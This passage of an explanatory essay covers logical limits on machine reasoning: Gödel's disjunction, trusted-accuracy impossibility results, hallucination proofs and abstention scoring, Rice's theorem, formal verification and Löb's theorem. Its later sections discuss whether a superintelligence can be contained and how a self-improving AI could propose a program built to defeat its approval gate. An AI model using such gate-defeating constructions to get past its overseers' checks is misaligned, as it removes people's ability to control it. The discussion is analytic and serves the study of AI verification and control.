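Turing expected intelligent machines to learn, but he saw that this might look paradoxical, because a machine's rules describe how it will respond to anything that could happen to it and so can't change. He answered that learning changes only less fundamental rules. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which legislators pass and repeal ordinary laws while the rules for making laws stay in place.

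A learning program is therefore still a Turing machine, but Gödel's theorem does not necessarily identify a truth that the program will miss. Suppose that a program L learns mathematics from books, teachers and its own attempts, and makes mistakes. If someone fixes all its lessons in advance, another program can run L and list everything it will ever assert. But Gödel's theorem also requires those assertions to be consistent. If L asserts both the axioms of arithmetic and a false calculation, its assertions are inconsistent, and every statement follows from them. L need not draw those consequences, just as Frege did not draw them from his inconsistent axioms, and it could assert the Gödel sentence of ZFC while still getting a multiplication wrong.

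The statements that L never withdraws may all be true, but there may be no program that can list them, as with the relabelling program described earlier. In that case, they don't form a formal system.

Turing's halting theorem does apply to fallible machines. If L's education stops at some moment, its way of answering yes-or-no questions is a fixed program. The construction used against the tester T then gives a program, P, about which this frozen copy of L will answer wrongly or not at all. This failure is definite, but it is predictable only on a question made for the purpose. After another lesson L may be right about P, and a critic would have to build a new program to make it fail. The theorem does not show which ordinary problems about whole numbers L will solve.

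### A language model that guesses and checks

A language model continues a text by computing a probability for each possible next piece and picking one, usually with some randomness. Almost any string of words has some chance of appearing, including a statement and its negation. Taken together, the model's possible outputs are therefore about as far from a consistent theory as they could be, and there is no particular truth that Gödel's theorem prevents the model from guessing.

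Turing gives a small example of guessing and then checking. Suppose we want a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. We could try 51, 52, 53 and so on, or pick numbers at random until one passes the test. The only answer is 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Most random guesses will be wrong, but a guesser that reports only numbers that pass the test will never give a wrong answer.

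The same arrangement works for mathematical proofs. A language model writes a proof, Lean checks every step, and the model tries again if there is an error. As long as nobody changes the axioms, every theorem that passes belongs to a single formal system, F, so Gödel's theorem does apply here. If F is consistent, no proof of F's Gödel sentence will pass the checker, whether a model or a mathematician submits it, so this limit does not separate people from machines.

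The model can also output a statement that F does not prove, such as the axiom that F is consistent, along with reasons to believe it. If F is consistent, it cannot prove that axiom, so anyone who accepts it relies on judgement that could be wrong, as mathematicians do when they consider new axioms.

The usefulness of the combination depends mostly on how good the guesses are, and the theorems have no bearing on that. Max Newman, a mathematician who worked with Turing at Manchester, made a similar point in a 1949 discussion recorded in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. He told the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi that a machine can produce Gödel sentences, because there is a definite rule for constructing them. Newman was interested instead in whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper, which seemed to require combining ideas in a new way. He thought logic could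 not settle this and people would have to investigate it by experiment.

### Gödel's either/or

Gödel objected that Turing had disregarded the fact that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses* (Avron, 2020) quotes this objection from a note that Gödel prepared for publication but never published. Turing's learning machines develop too, so development alone can't distinguish minds from machines.

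Gödel made his most careful statement on the subject in his Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951. He distinguished "objective" mathematics, all the mathematical statements that are true, from "subjective" mathematics, all those that people can prove. His theorem shows directly that no sound formal system contains all of objective mathematics, but any conclusion about subjective mathematics requires a further argument.

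A statement is humanly provable if an idealised mathematician could prove it. Gödel imagined this mathematician as someone who never dies, and he assumed that whatever such a person can prove is true.

1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the humanly provable statements of arithmetic. Then these are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. All humanly provable statements are true, so F is sound and therefore consistent.
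3. By the second incompleteness theorem, F does not prove Cons(F), the statement that F is consistent. But Cons(F) is true.
4. F does not prove the negation of Cons(F) either, because the negation is false and F is sound.
5. So Cons(F) is a statement of arithmetic that no human being could ever prove or refute.

Gödel stated that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human proof could settle them. Philosophers call this Gödel's disjunction. It implies that if a machine matches the mind, such unsolvable problems exist. Gödel pointed out that both alternatives could be true.

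The second option would be strange but not absurd. A finite rule would produce everything people can prove, but nobody could know with mathematical certainty that all its results were correct. Gödel remarked that people in this position would mistake their inability to understand themselves for boundlessness. Benacerraf later raised the same possibility against Lucas.

Gödel thought that either option counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, it can't be reduced to the brain, which he took to be a finite machine made of neurons. If there are unsolvable problems, he argued, mathematics can't be purely a human creation, because a creator knows everything about what he creates. The second inference is weak, because people invented chess without knowing whether White can force a win. The first assumes that a Turing machine could do whatever the brain does, which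 Penrose denies.

The first option would mean that mechanism is false, at least for an immortal and unerring mathematician. The second would put some problems beyond people's reach, but would give no reason to think that machines must fall short of people. A mechanist who accepts the disjunction therefore has to accept the second option, and can do so without giving up any claim about human-level AI.

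### Why Gödel preferred the first option

Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and can solve every mathematical problem. According to the logician Hao Wang, who recorded his conversations with Gödel, Gödel shared Hilbert's confidence that every question about whole numbers has an answer that people can find. He thought reason would be irrational if it posed questions that only reason could answer but could never answer them.

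He could also point to how mathematicians get past each gap his theorem reveals. Peano Arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves it. Third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets, proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on. Koellner warns against concluding from this that no formal system can prove everything humans can. A program can generate this whole series, so a person who works through it has not yet gone beyond every machine.

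Gödel preferred the first option but did not claim to have proved it. To derive it from the disjunction, one would have to rule out the second option by showing that people could in principle settle every question of arithmetic. The view that reason must be able to answer its own questions expresses a hope and doesn't prove that they could.

Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to show how much is assumed in claiming that an idealised mind could settle the consistency of every formal system. If the hypothesis is true, adding it to Peano Arithmetic as an axiom gives a sound, and therefore consistent, system. If it is false, a finite calculation shows this, and Peano Arithmetic can carry out that calculation, so the new system is inconsistent. Knowing whether this one system is consistent therefore amounts to knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is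 true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, this was a major open problem, with a one-million-dollar prize from the Clay Institute for resolving it. A mind that could settle the consistency of every formal system could answer all questions of this type. No machine can do that, so anyone who says the mind can is already assuming that the mind is not a machine.

### Knowing that one is a machine

Logicians have since worked out what follows if one writes down assumptions about human provability as axioms. Koellner does this in a theory called EAT, which builds on work by the American logician William Reinhardt in the 1980s. EAT adds to Peano Arithmetic the standard rules for truth and a symbol K, meaning "the idealised mind can prove that". Its axioms for K are:

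- The mind can prove every truth of elementary logic.
- If it can prove A and can prove "if A, then B", it can prove B.
- Whatever it can prove is true.
- If it can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A.

Koellner also assumes that the mind can prove the axioms of EAT. These assumptions are very generous, since most truths of elementary logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. He grants them because they make it easier to show that the mind surpasses machines, so a failure to show it is more telling.

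Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction from these assumptions. He also distinguished three claims a mechanist might make. In the table, Fₑ stands for everything that the formal system with code number e proves.

| Claim | In symbols | Consistent with EAT? |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind. | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can prove that some machine matches it. | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Yes (Carlson) |
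| There is a particular machine that the mind can prove matches it. | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | No (Reinhardt) |

The last claim fails by the reasoning Benacerraf used against Lucas. If the mind could prove that its theorems were exactly those of Fₑ, then Fₑ would prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

The middle claim is much harder to deal with. Reinhardt conjectured that it was consistent with EAT, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. So an idealised mind could know that it was a machine without being able to know which one. Likewise, people can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had mistaken an argument against the last claim for one against the first.

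These results show that nobody can refute mechanism from the axioms of EAT, but they do not make mechanism more probable. Koellner tried to include in those axioms everything Lucas and Penrose had assumed, and he could not think of any other assumption they relied on.

Gödel told Wang that if someone could clear up the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". DTK, the theory of truth in which Koellner tested Penrose's second argument, can deal with such concepts, but it settles neither option. According to the abstract of a talk on this work, PhilEvents' *Gödel’s Disjunction*, this holds for restricted versions of the two options, while DTK proves that the fully general versions are indeterminate.

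### Whose mind?

Gödel called his disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner thinks the proof in EAT vindicates that description. Avron disagrees. Tarski proved that no formal system has exactly the truths of arithmetic as its theorems. So for any set of arithmetical statements, either the set differs from the set of truths or no formal system produces it. If the set is "what people can prove", this gives Gödel's disjunction. But one could just as well choose "what machines can prove", so we learn nothing special about people from the argument. The argument also works only if the chosen set is well defined, and we can't establish mathematically that "what people can prove" is.

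The first complaint is not very damaging, because an easy proof is still a proof. The complaint about vagueness is more serious. Mathematicians disagree about which methods of proof are acceptable, and Avron shows that these disagreements affect arithmetic, although Penrose suggested that they concern only enormous infinite sets and hardly affect it. Suppose one mathematician is certain that a strong axiom about infinite sets is true, and another is not. The first can be certain that ZFC with this axiom is consistent, which is a statement of arithmetic, but the second may have no way to know it. So "the human mind" can't refer to both of them.

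Minds also change over time. Avron imagines that Lucas learns, late in life, that the statements he could have proved at an earlier date were exactly the theorems of a certain formal system. He could then see that the system's Gödel sentence is true. This is consistent with his not having been able to know it earlier, because he has since learned something new. Avron thinks the debate should have compared people with robots that learn and forget.

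These criticisms are compatible with the proof in EAT. The proof shows that anything satisfying the axioms for K also satisfies the disjunction. Whether any person or community satisfies those axioms is not a mathematical question. Koellner is also sceptical of the terms of the debate, and compares joining it to entering Kafka's castle.

Avron then suggests that ZFC, the set theory mathematicians ordinarily use, might match human mathematicians, at least for claims that no whole number has some checkable property. Avron thinks it plausible that people could establish each ZFC theorem of this kind with complete certainty, by one safe method or another, without ever being equally certain that ZFC is consistent. People usually trust ZFC because more than a century of intensive use has turned up no contradiction, which is good evidence but not a proof. Gödel left room for this possibility in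 a footnote to the Gibbs lecture. He held that people contradict themselves if they say they can see that a whole system is correct and that it contains all of mathematics, but not if they say only that they expect to be able to see the truth of its axioms one after another.

Something similar seems to have happened already, on a smaller scale. Predicativists are mathematicians who refuse to define a set by referring to a totality that includes it. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently described formal systems that, they argued, prove exactly the arithmetical statements a predicativist can prove. A predicativist can prove each theorem of these systems, but can't see that the systems as a whole are correct without giving up predicativism. Avron, a predicativist, accepts that if Feferman was right, Avron's own mathematical mind is equivalent to a Turing machine. Avron says this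 is no insult, and finds it hard to believe that Lucas and Penrose are any different.

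## Whether an AI can be always right, trusted and as capable as people

Turing thought that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent. Some computer scientists now defend more precise versions of this view. They hold that machines can be as capable as people despite the logical limits, but that these limits mean a capable machine must sometimes err. One of their proofs concerns AI systems that people trust never to be wrong. Several others concern language models, which sometimes "hallucinate", or confidently state plausible falsehoods.

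### At most two out of three

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system that can either answer a question or abstain by replying "don't know". They define three properties that people might want it to have:

- *Accuracy.* The system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain as often as it likes. If it makes random choices, every answer it has any chance of giving must be right.
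- *Trust.* Some group of people assume that the system is accurate. They may rely on a proof or on a long record of tests, and they may be mistaken.
- *Human-level reasoning.* Whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that a system can have at most two of these properties, a result they presented at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. The proof adapts the halting argument. Suppose that a system A examines programs and replies "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know", always within a finite time. Now write this program:

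```
program G:
    if A(G) is "halts", loop for ever
    otherwise, stop
```

Like the tester T in the halting proof, A would be wrong about this program whether it replied "halts" or "does not halt". But unlike T, A may reply "don't know". If A is accurate, it gives that reply, and G stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts. That person has solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A is not a human-level reasoner by the definition above.

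Telling A that it is accurate would not help. A could then work through the person's proof, but answering "halts" would make that answer false.

If A might run forever, G might too, so the general proof uses a program that avoids this. Its input is a program P together with a supposed record of A's run on P. If the record is faulty, or does not end with A certifying that P halts on every input, the program stops. Otherwise it runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output. If A is accurate, this program always halts, because it runs P only when A has certified P. But if A certified this program, then given its own text and the record of that certification, it would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible, so an accurate A never certifies it.

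Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning by treating each step of a program as a move in a puzzle and stopping as the goal. They also give a time-limited version, where the question is whether a program stops within T steps. Their program runs A on this question about itself, stops at once if A replies that it will not stop in time, and otherwise loops forever. If A gave that reply with more than a few steps to spare, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. So A must either abstain or take nearly T steps. A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines, even if T is a trillion, that the program will not stop within T steps, because it stops only after A has said that it won't.

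### Calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version of the theorem for systems that can be wrong some of the time, so the result does not depend on perfect accuracy. In this version, A makes random choices, so it may reply differently to the same question, and the programs it examines may make random choices too. They call A calibrated if, whenever it replies "halts" with a probability p above zero, the program's actual chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. The same goes for "does not halt", and A may still abstain.

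Their new program runs A on the program's own text many times and uses a statistical test to decide whether p is above or below one half. The program loops forever if the result is "above" and stops if it is "below". The test is wrong at most 1% of the time, unless p is exactly one half, in which case it usually never finishes.

- If p is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1% of the time, but calibration requires more than 25%.
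- If p is exactly 0.5, it halts at most 10% of the time, but calibration requires at least 25%.
- If p is above zero but below 0.5, it halts at least 99% of the time, but calibration requires less than 75%.

So p must be zero. A calibrated system never replies "halts" about this program, which halts at least 99% of the time. (The proof concludes that A always abstains, but the definition would also let it reply "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.)

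This relaxes the demand for accuracy less than it may appear to. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, averaged over many days, it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. The definition here applies to every program separately, so a system that is right about a billion programs and confidently wrong about one is not calibrated. The theorem therefore does not rule out a human-level system that is almost always right.

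### What such a system would lose

By this definition, a system that fails even one question is less than human-level. An AI that solved every famous open problem in mathematics would still fail if it could not certify G. Most people would also fail, because they could not prove every theorem that other people have proved.

One can also write the program about a person. Alice is a careful programmer who never gives a wrong answer about whether a program halts, but sometimes says "don't know". Suppose a program sends Alice its own text and waits a day. If she replies "halts", it loops forever, and otherwise it stops. To stay accurate, Alice must not reply "halts", although she can see as well as anyone that the program will stop. Bob, who trusts her, can say that it halts. By the same definition, Alice is not a human-level reasoner. Her case is like Whiteley's sentence about Lucas, which everyone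 except Lucas could consistently assert.

A second AI can take Bob's place. If B trusts A, it can reply "halts" about G, and it will be right if A is accurate. For the simple version of G, B does not even need to trust A. If A always replies within a minute, B can run G and watch it stop shortly afterwards. B has its own program that it cannot certify, but a third AI or a person who trusts B can. So for each accurate reasoner there is a question that it must leave to others, whether it is a person or a machine. (The obvious shortcut, in which A simply trusts itself, runs into Löb's theorem, which the next section covers.)

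The comparison between A and the person who trusts it is also uneven. Under the definition of trust, someone can trust A merely because it has passed many tests. Their conclusion that G halts is then only as certain as those tests, and may be false if A is not in fact accurate. So the person can risk being wrong, which A cannot do if it is to be accurate. Turing complained of a similar unfairness in 1947.

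The definition also has the odd consequence that A can stop being a human-level reasoner without changing. Suppose A is accurate and can solve everything people can prove, but nobody trusts it. Then nobody can use its accuracy to prove that G halts. Once one person starts to assume that A is accurate, A is no longer a human-level reasoner.

Panigrahy and Sharan concede much of this. They say their result concerns the worst case, and the system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They also say looser definitions of the three properties might be compatible and still useful. Engineers could train a new version of A to certify G, but a similar program about the new version would then exist. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not argue that people reason better than machines, and they accept that people are error-prone.

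They do suggest that programs that call the AI checking them may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. That seems right, since developers already use AI systems to review software that calls an AI. But G also has to do the opposite of whatever the reviewer concludes, and developers have no reason to write ordinary software that way.

The theorem shows that an AI that never errs, and that people rightly trust, must leave unanswered some question that those people can answer. But the questions in the proof are about the AI itself, and answering them is not a noticeable part of people's intellectual work. So the result gives no reason to doubt that an accurate, trusted system could do that work.

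### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer and a program can compute it. A language model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

They then list the models and the questions, and choose the correct answers so that each model fails. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the construction looks like this:

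| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Each correct answer is the opposite of the one in bold, so Model 0 is wrong about Question 0, Model 1 about Question 1, and so on. The real proof lists every stage of every model's training as a separate entry, so further training does not help. A second construction allows more than two possible answers and makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of every model listed up to that point. Model 5 is then wrong about Question 5 and all of the infinitely many questions after it.

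The proof is valid, but its "correct answers" are defined without regard to facts. If Question 0 is "Is Paris the capital of France?" and Model 0 answers yes, the correct answer in the proof's world is no. One could do the same to any person by defining the correct answer as the opposite of whatever that person says.

A program can also avoid all mistakes in this world by running the listed models and changing their answers in the same way as the proof. Xu and colleagues count any program that always produces an output as a language model, so by their definition this program is a language model that does not hallucinate there, though it is not on the list. The theorem shows that no model can be right in every possible world, but a model only needs to be right in the actual one. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because the formal world is part of it, but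 the real world contains no rule that the truth must differ from a given model's answers.

Their paper also makes a more realistic argument, about running time. Listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so a model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n cannot do it when n is large. For n = 50, the list has more than a quadrillion entries. This limit is real, but people cannot write out the list either, and both people and models can decline to try.

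Others have continued to use the first argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from it that every model will hallucinate on some queries, however large and well trained. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the limit by asking a model for a grammatically correct sentence that it cannot generate, and counts silence or refusal as a failure. People could not meet this request either, because nobody can write a sentence that they are incapable of writing.

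Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a language model as an auction in which the parts of the model hold different knowledge and bid to influence the answer. Ideally, the parts would report their knowledge truthfully, every relevant part would contribute, and the combined answer would be the best available and no more confident than the parts justify. Karpowicz proves that a model cannot meet all of these conditions when its parts compete over a fact they share. He gives related results for parts that report probabilities, and for the way a transformer, the usual design of a language model, adds up the contributions of its parts.

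This theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It establishes excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer, and the amount depends on how one divides the model into parts. Karpowicz says that it does not prove that every model or every query must fail. His example is a question about the outcome of trade talks, put to a model that has information that the talks took place but not about how they ended. The model could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find this reply irritating and unsatisfying, but it is true and uses all the information the model has.

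### Answering "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explicitly reply to Xu's paper. They describe a system that uses a database to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, so hallucination is not inevitable.

Xu and colleagues had considered this possibility. They accept that a model which never answers will never hallucinate, and that their main theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside sources such as databases. But they say that if a model answers even one question outside its training examples, it will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is true, because one can always define a world in which that answer is wrong. But it adds little to Turing's remark that any method of generalising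 from limited evidence will sometimes err, a remark that applies to people too.

The system with the database is not much of a language model, and Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination is hard to avoid for base models. These are models that have only learned to imitate a large body of text, before any further training. Suppose that the text states many people's birthdays, and that 20% of these statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that Turing devised and I. J. Good published, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be ones that had not appeared before. A good imitation of the text will state birthdays in these cases too, but the model has no information about the dates and will nearly always be wrong. More exactly, if s is the share of facts that appear once among N training examples, then with at least 99% probability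 the error rate is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20% and a billion examples, the formula gives about 19% minus δ, where δ is the gap between how often the model and the text produce the responses that the model rates as likely. Training a model to imitate text tends to make δ small. Further training can make the model say "I don't know" much more often than the text does. δ can then be large enough that the formula no longer implies the model must make any errors.

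According to Kalai and colleagues, this further training has not removed hallucinations partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets the best score. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If its chance of being right is p, answering then earns on average

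p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

### Error rates in use

The proofs that construct a truth to contradict the models don't imply that a model will often be wrong in use, because the infinitely many questions it gets wrong may be ones that almost nobody asks. However people use a model, some finite set of questions accounts for 99.9999% of what they ask, and the model can be right about all of these without contradicting the theorems. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts Xu's theorem but argues that such errors can be so rare that they hardly matter.

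Actual error rates depend heavily on when a model abstains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. The older model still got slightly more right, 24% against 22%, so it would rank higher on a test that counts only right answers.

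Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple way to make four leading models from late 2025 abstain more often. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the results for 4,326 questions, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

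| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and just over two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones. Many errors remained because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers need not be random guesses, and that checks based on agreement can miss consistent errors. For instance, a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. A model can avoid errors by saying "I don't know", but to do so it must be able to tell when it doesn't know.

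Models differ greatly in this ability. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe species and told them that they could answer "NA" if they did not know a species. The models made up answers for anywhere from 0.5% of the species (GPT-5-nano) to 92% (a small Llama model). Xu's theorem applies equally to both models, so it cannot explain the difference.

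## Limits on checking programs and on trusting one's own reasoning

If even the best AI systems sometimes err, people will want to check a system before they rely on it. The ideal check would be a program that reads another program's code and determines whether it will ever do harm. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can do this for every program, and some writers have concluded that nobody can show an advanced AI to be safe. An AI that improves itself would also have to check its own successors, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 complicates that task.

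### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about properties of a program's behaviour, such as "answers every input with 0". Any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have such a property or both lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as "has fewer than 100 instructions", which is easy to check. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

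> *Rice's theorem.* For any non-trivial property of behaviour, no algorithm correctly determines, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Suppose that a program C tests for the property and is always right. Let Idle be a program that runs for ever on every input, and suppose that Idle lacks the property. (If Idle has it, use the opposite property, which C can test for equally well.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program S has it. Now take any program R and write this one:

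```
program Q, given input x:
    run R
    when R stops, run S on x
```

If R halts, Q behaves exactly like S and has the property. If R runs for ever, Q behaves like Idle and lacks it. So we could use C's answer about Q to tell whether R halts. We can write such a Q for every R, so C would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice (1953) concluded in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no general method can get any information about behaviour from a program. He immediately added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

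The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes answers "not sure". For example, a phone could block any app whose code contains a command for deleting files. If apps have no other way to delete files, no app that passes can delete one. The phone will also block some harmless apps that contain the command but never run it.

### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any person. The paper attracted wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. The researchers grant that someone might write perfect safety rules in a programming language, and ask whether those rules could guarantee that the AI does no harm.

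By their definition, a control program contains the AI if it blocks the AI whenever running the AI would harm people, and allows the AI to run otherwise. The control program therefore needs a test for harm. To show that no such test exists, they describe a program that runs an arbitrary program R in isolation and then does something harmful. This program does harm exactly when R halts, so a test for harm would solve the halting problem.

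This establishes that no test works for all programs. To reach a conclusion about AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, but they think it works only for highly restricted programs. They also think nobody could impose such restrictions on a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change.

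The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The reply adds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

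The first point is enough to defeat the argument. The second is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code, but an operating system also runs whatever programs people give it, and engineers have proved important facts about one. The definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires, because the control program must allow everything harmless. The theorem does not rule out a control program that blocks whatever it cannot show to be harmless. Such a program would keep people safe, though it would make the AI less useful.

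Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers". Among simple Turing machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most marks before it stops, and no algorithm can identify it for every number of states. When they wrote, even the five-state case was open, and no one had managed to analyse about 40 of the machines. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that case with a computer-checked proof that covered all the remaining machines and confirmed the record-holder from 1989 as the busy beaver.

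### Programs built together with their proofs

An engineer who wants a reliable program can write the program and its proof together, instead of starting with unknown code and testing it. She can simplify the program wherever she gets stuck on the proof. A proof checker then only has to check the proof she supplies.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core that controls what other programs may do with a computer's memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what a mathematical specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools, whereas designing and writing the code took about two. Later proofs showed that no program running on a suitably configured seL4 can change memory it has no permission to change. A system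 can therefore run arbitrary programs and still have a provable safety property.

CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, translates C programs into machine code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Leroy's team didn't need such an algorithm, because they proved that each step of CompCert's translation preserves behaviour. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers on millions of randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. After about six years of processor time on CompCert, they had found errors only in parts that the proof did not then cover.

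A proof of this kind guarantees only what its specification states, and only if its assumptions about the hardware are true. The proofs of seL4 assume that the processor works as described, and they do not rule out leaks through the timing of the processor's operations. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which exploit such timing in most modern processors.

Nobody has done the same for a large neural network. Rice's theorem is not the main reason, because a language model takes a fixed number of steps to compute its next piece of text and can take in only finitely many texts, so one could in principle check them all. But with 100,000 possible pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 pieces, which is too many to check in practice.

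Proofs avoid checking cases one by one because they use the reasons a program works. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow writes that, despite Rice's theorem, people knew how most well-designed programs were supposed to work, but they do not understand how neural networks compute what they do. Training produces billions of numbers but no explanation that an engineer could turn into a proof.

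Small networks are easier to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified properties of networks for helping aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. They proved, for example, that a network would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead, approaching and within a certain range. They also proved that no method can check such properties efficiently in every case, unless P = NP. Later tools can check much larger networks, but mostly for narrow properties, such as whether a network gives a picture the same label after tiny changes.

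A specification is even harder to write. "Cannot change this part of memory" can be stated exactly in mathematics, but nobody has done the same for "does not harm people". Alfonseca and colleagues assumed from the start that this problem was solved, but it may be the larger one.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one can in principle verify a fixed, finite system at a single moment, although doing so may be impractical. A system that rewrites itself is harder to verify. Whether it will still be safe after its next change is another non-trivial property, and Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and is therefore no longer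 general, can have a lasting certificate of safety. A second AI could not supply the certificate either, because it would also need a supervisor.

This conclusion again treats a result about all programs taken together as if it held for each one. A particular system can keep part of itself fixed, as Turing suggested when he compared a learning machine to the Constitution. Programs running on seL4 can rewrite themselves any number of times without gaining access to protected memory. Gumbau Mezquita classifies such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. They do have drawbacks, but the proof does not show that a system restricted in this way must be narrow.

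Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an AI that proposes new versions of itself to an automatic gate, which should accept a version exactly when it is a real improvement. Suppose the present version fails at some task, and the AI proposes a program that runs the gate on its own code, fails the task if the gate accepts, and succeeds if the gate rejects. The gate is wrong either way. Letting the gate use randomness does not help, even if it only has to be right two thirds of the time. Hiding the gate's code may keep the AI from finding such a program, but the program still exists.

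Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a human reviewer, because such a gate is not a computable procedure. That is true only if mechanism is false. If a program could reproduce the reviewer's verdicts, a proposal that ran this program and did the opposite would defeat the reviewer too.

Time limits restore a weaker form of the guarantee. If the gate checks finitely many proposals and allows each a fixed number of steps, it can run them all and pick one that scores better within the limit. The troublesome program then fails because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which would exceed its own time limit.

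### Löb's theorem and the approval of successors

An AI could also demand a proof before it accepts a change. It then has to decide how far to trust proofs it has not yet seen. The second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent system from proving its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this limit to any statement A, since the system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can also prove A itself.

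> *Löb's theorem.* Let F be a formal system with enough arithmetic for the second incompleteness theorem. If F proves "if F proves A, then A", then F proves A.

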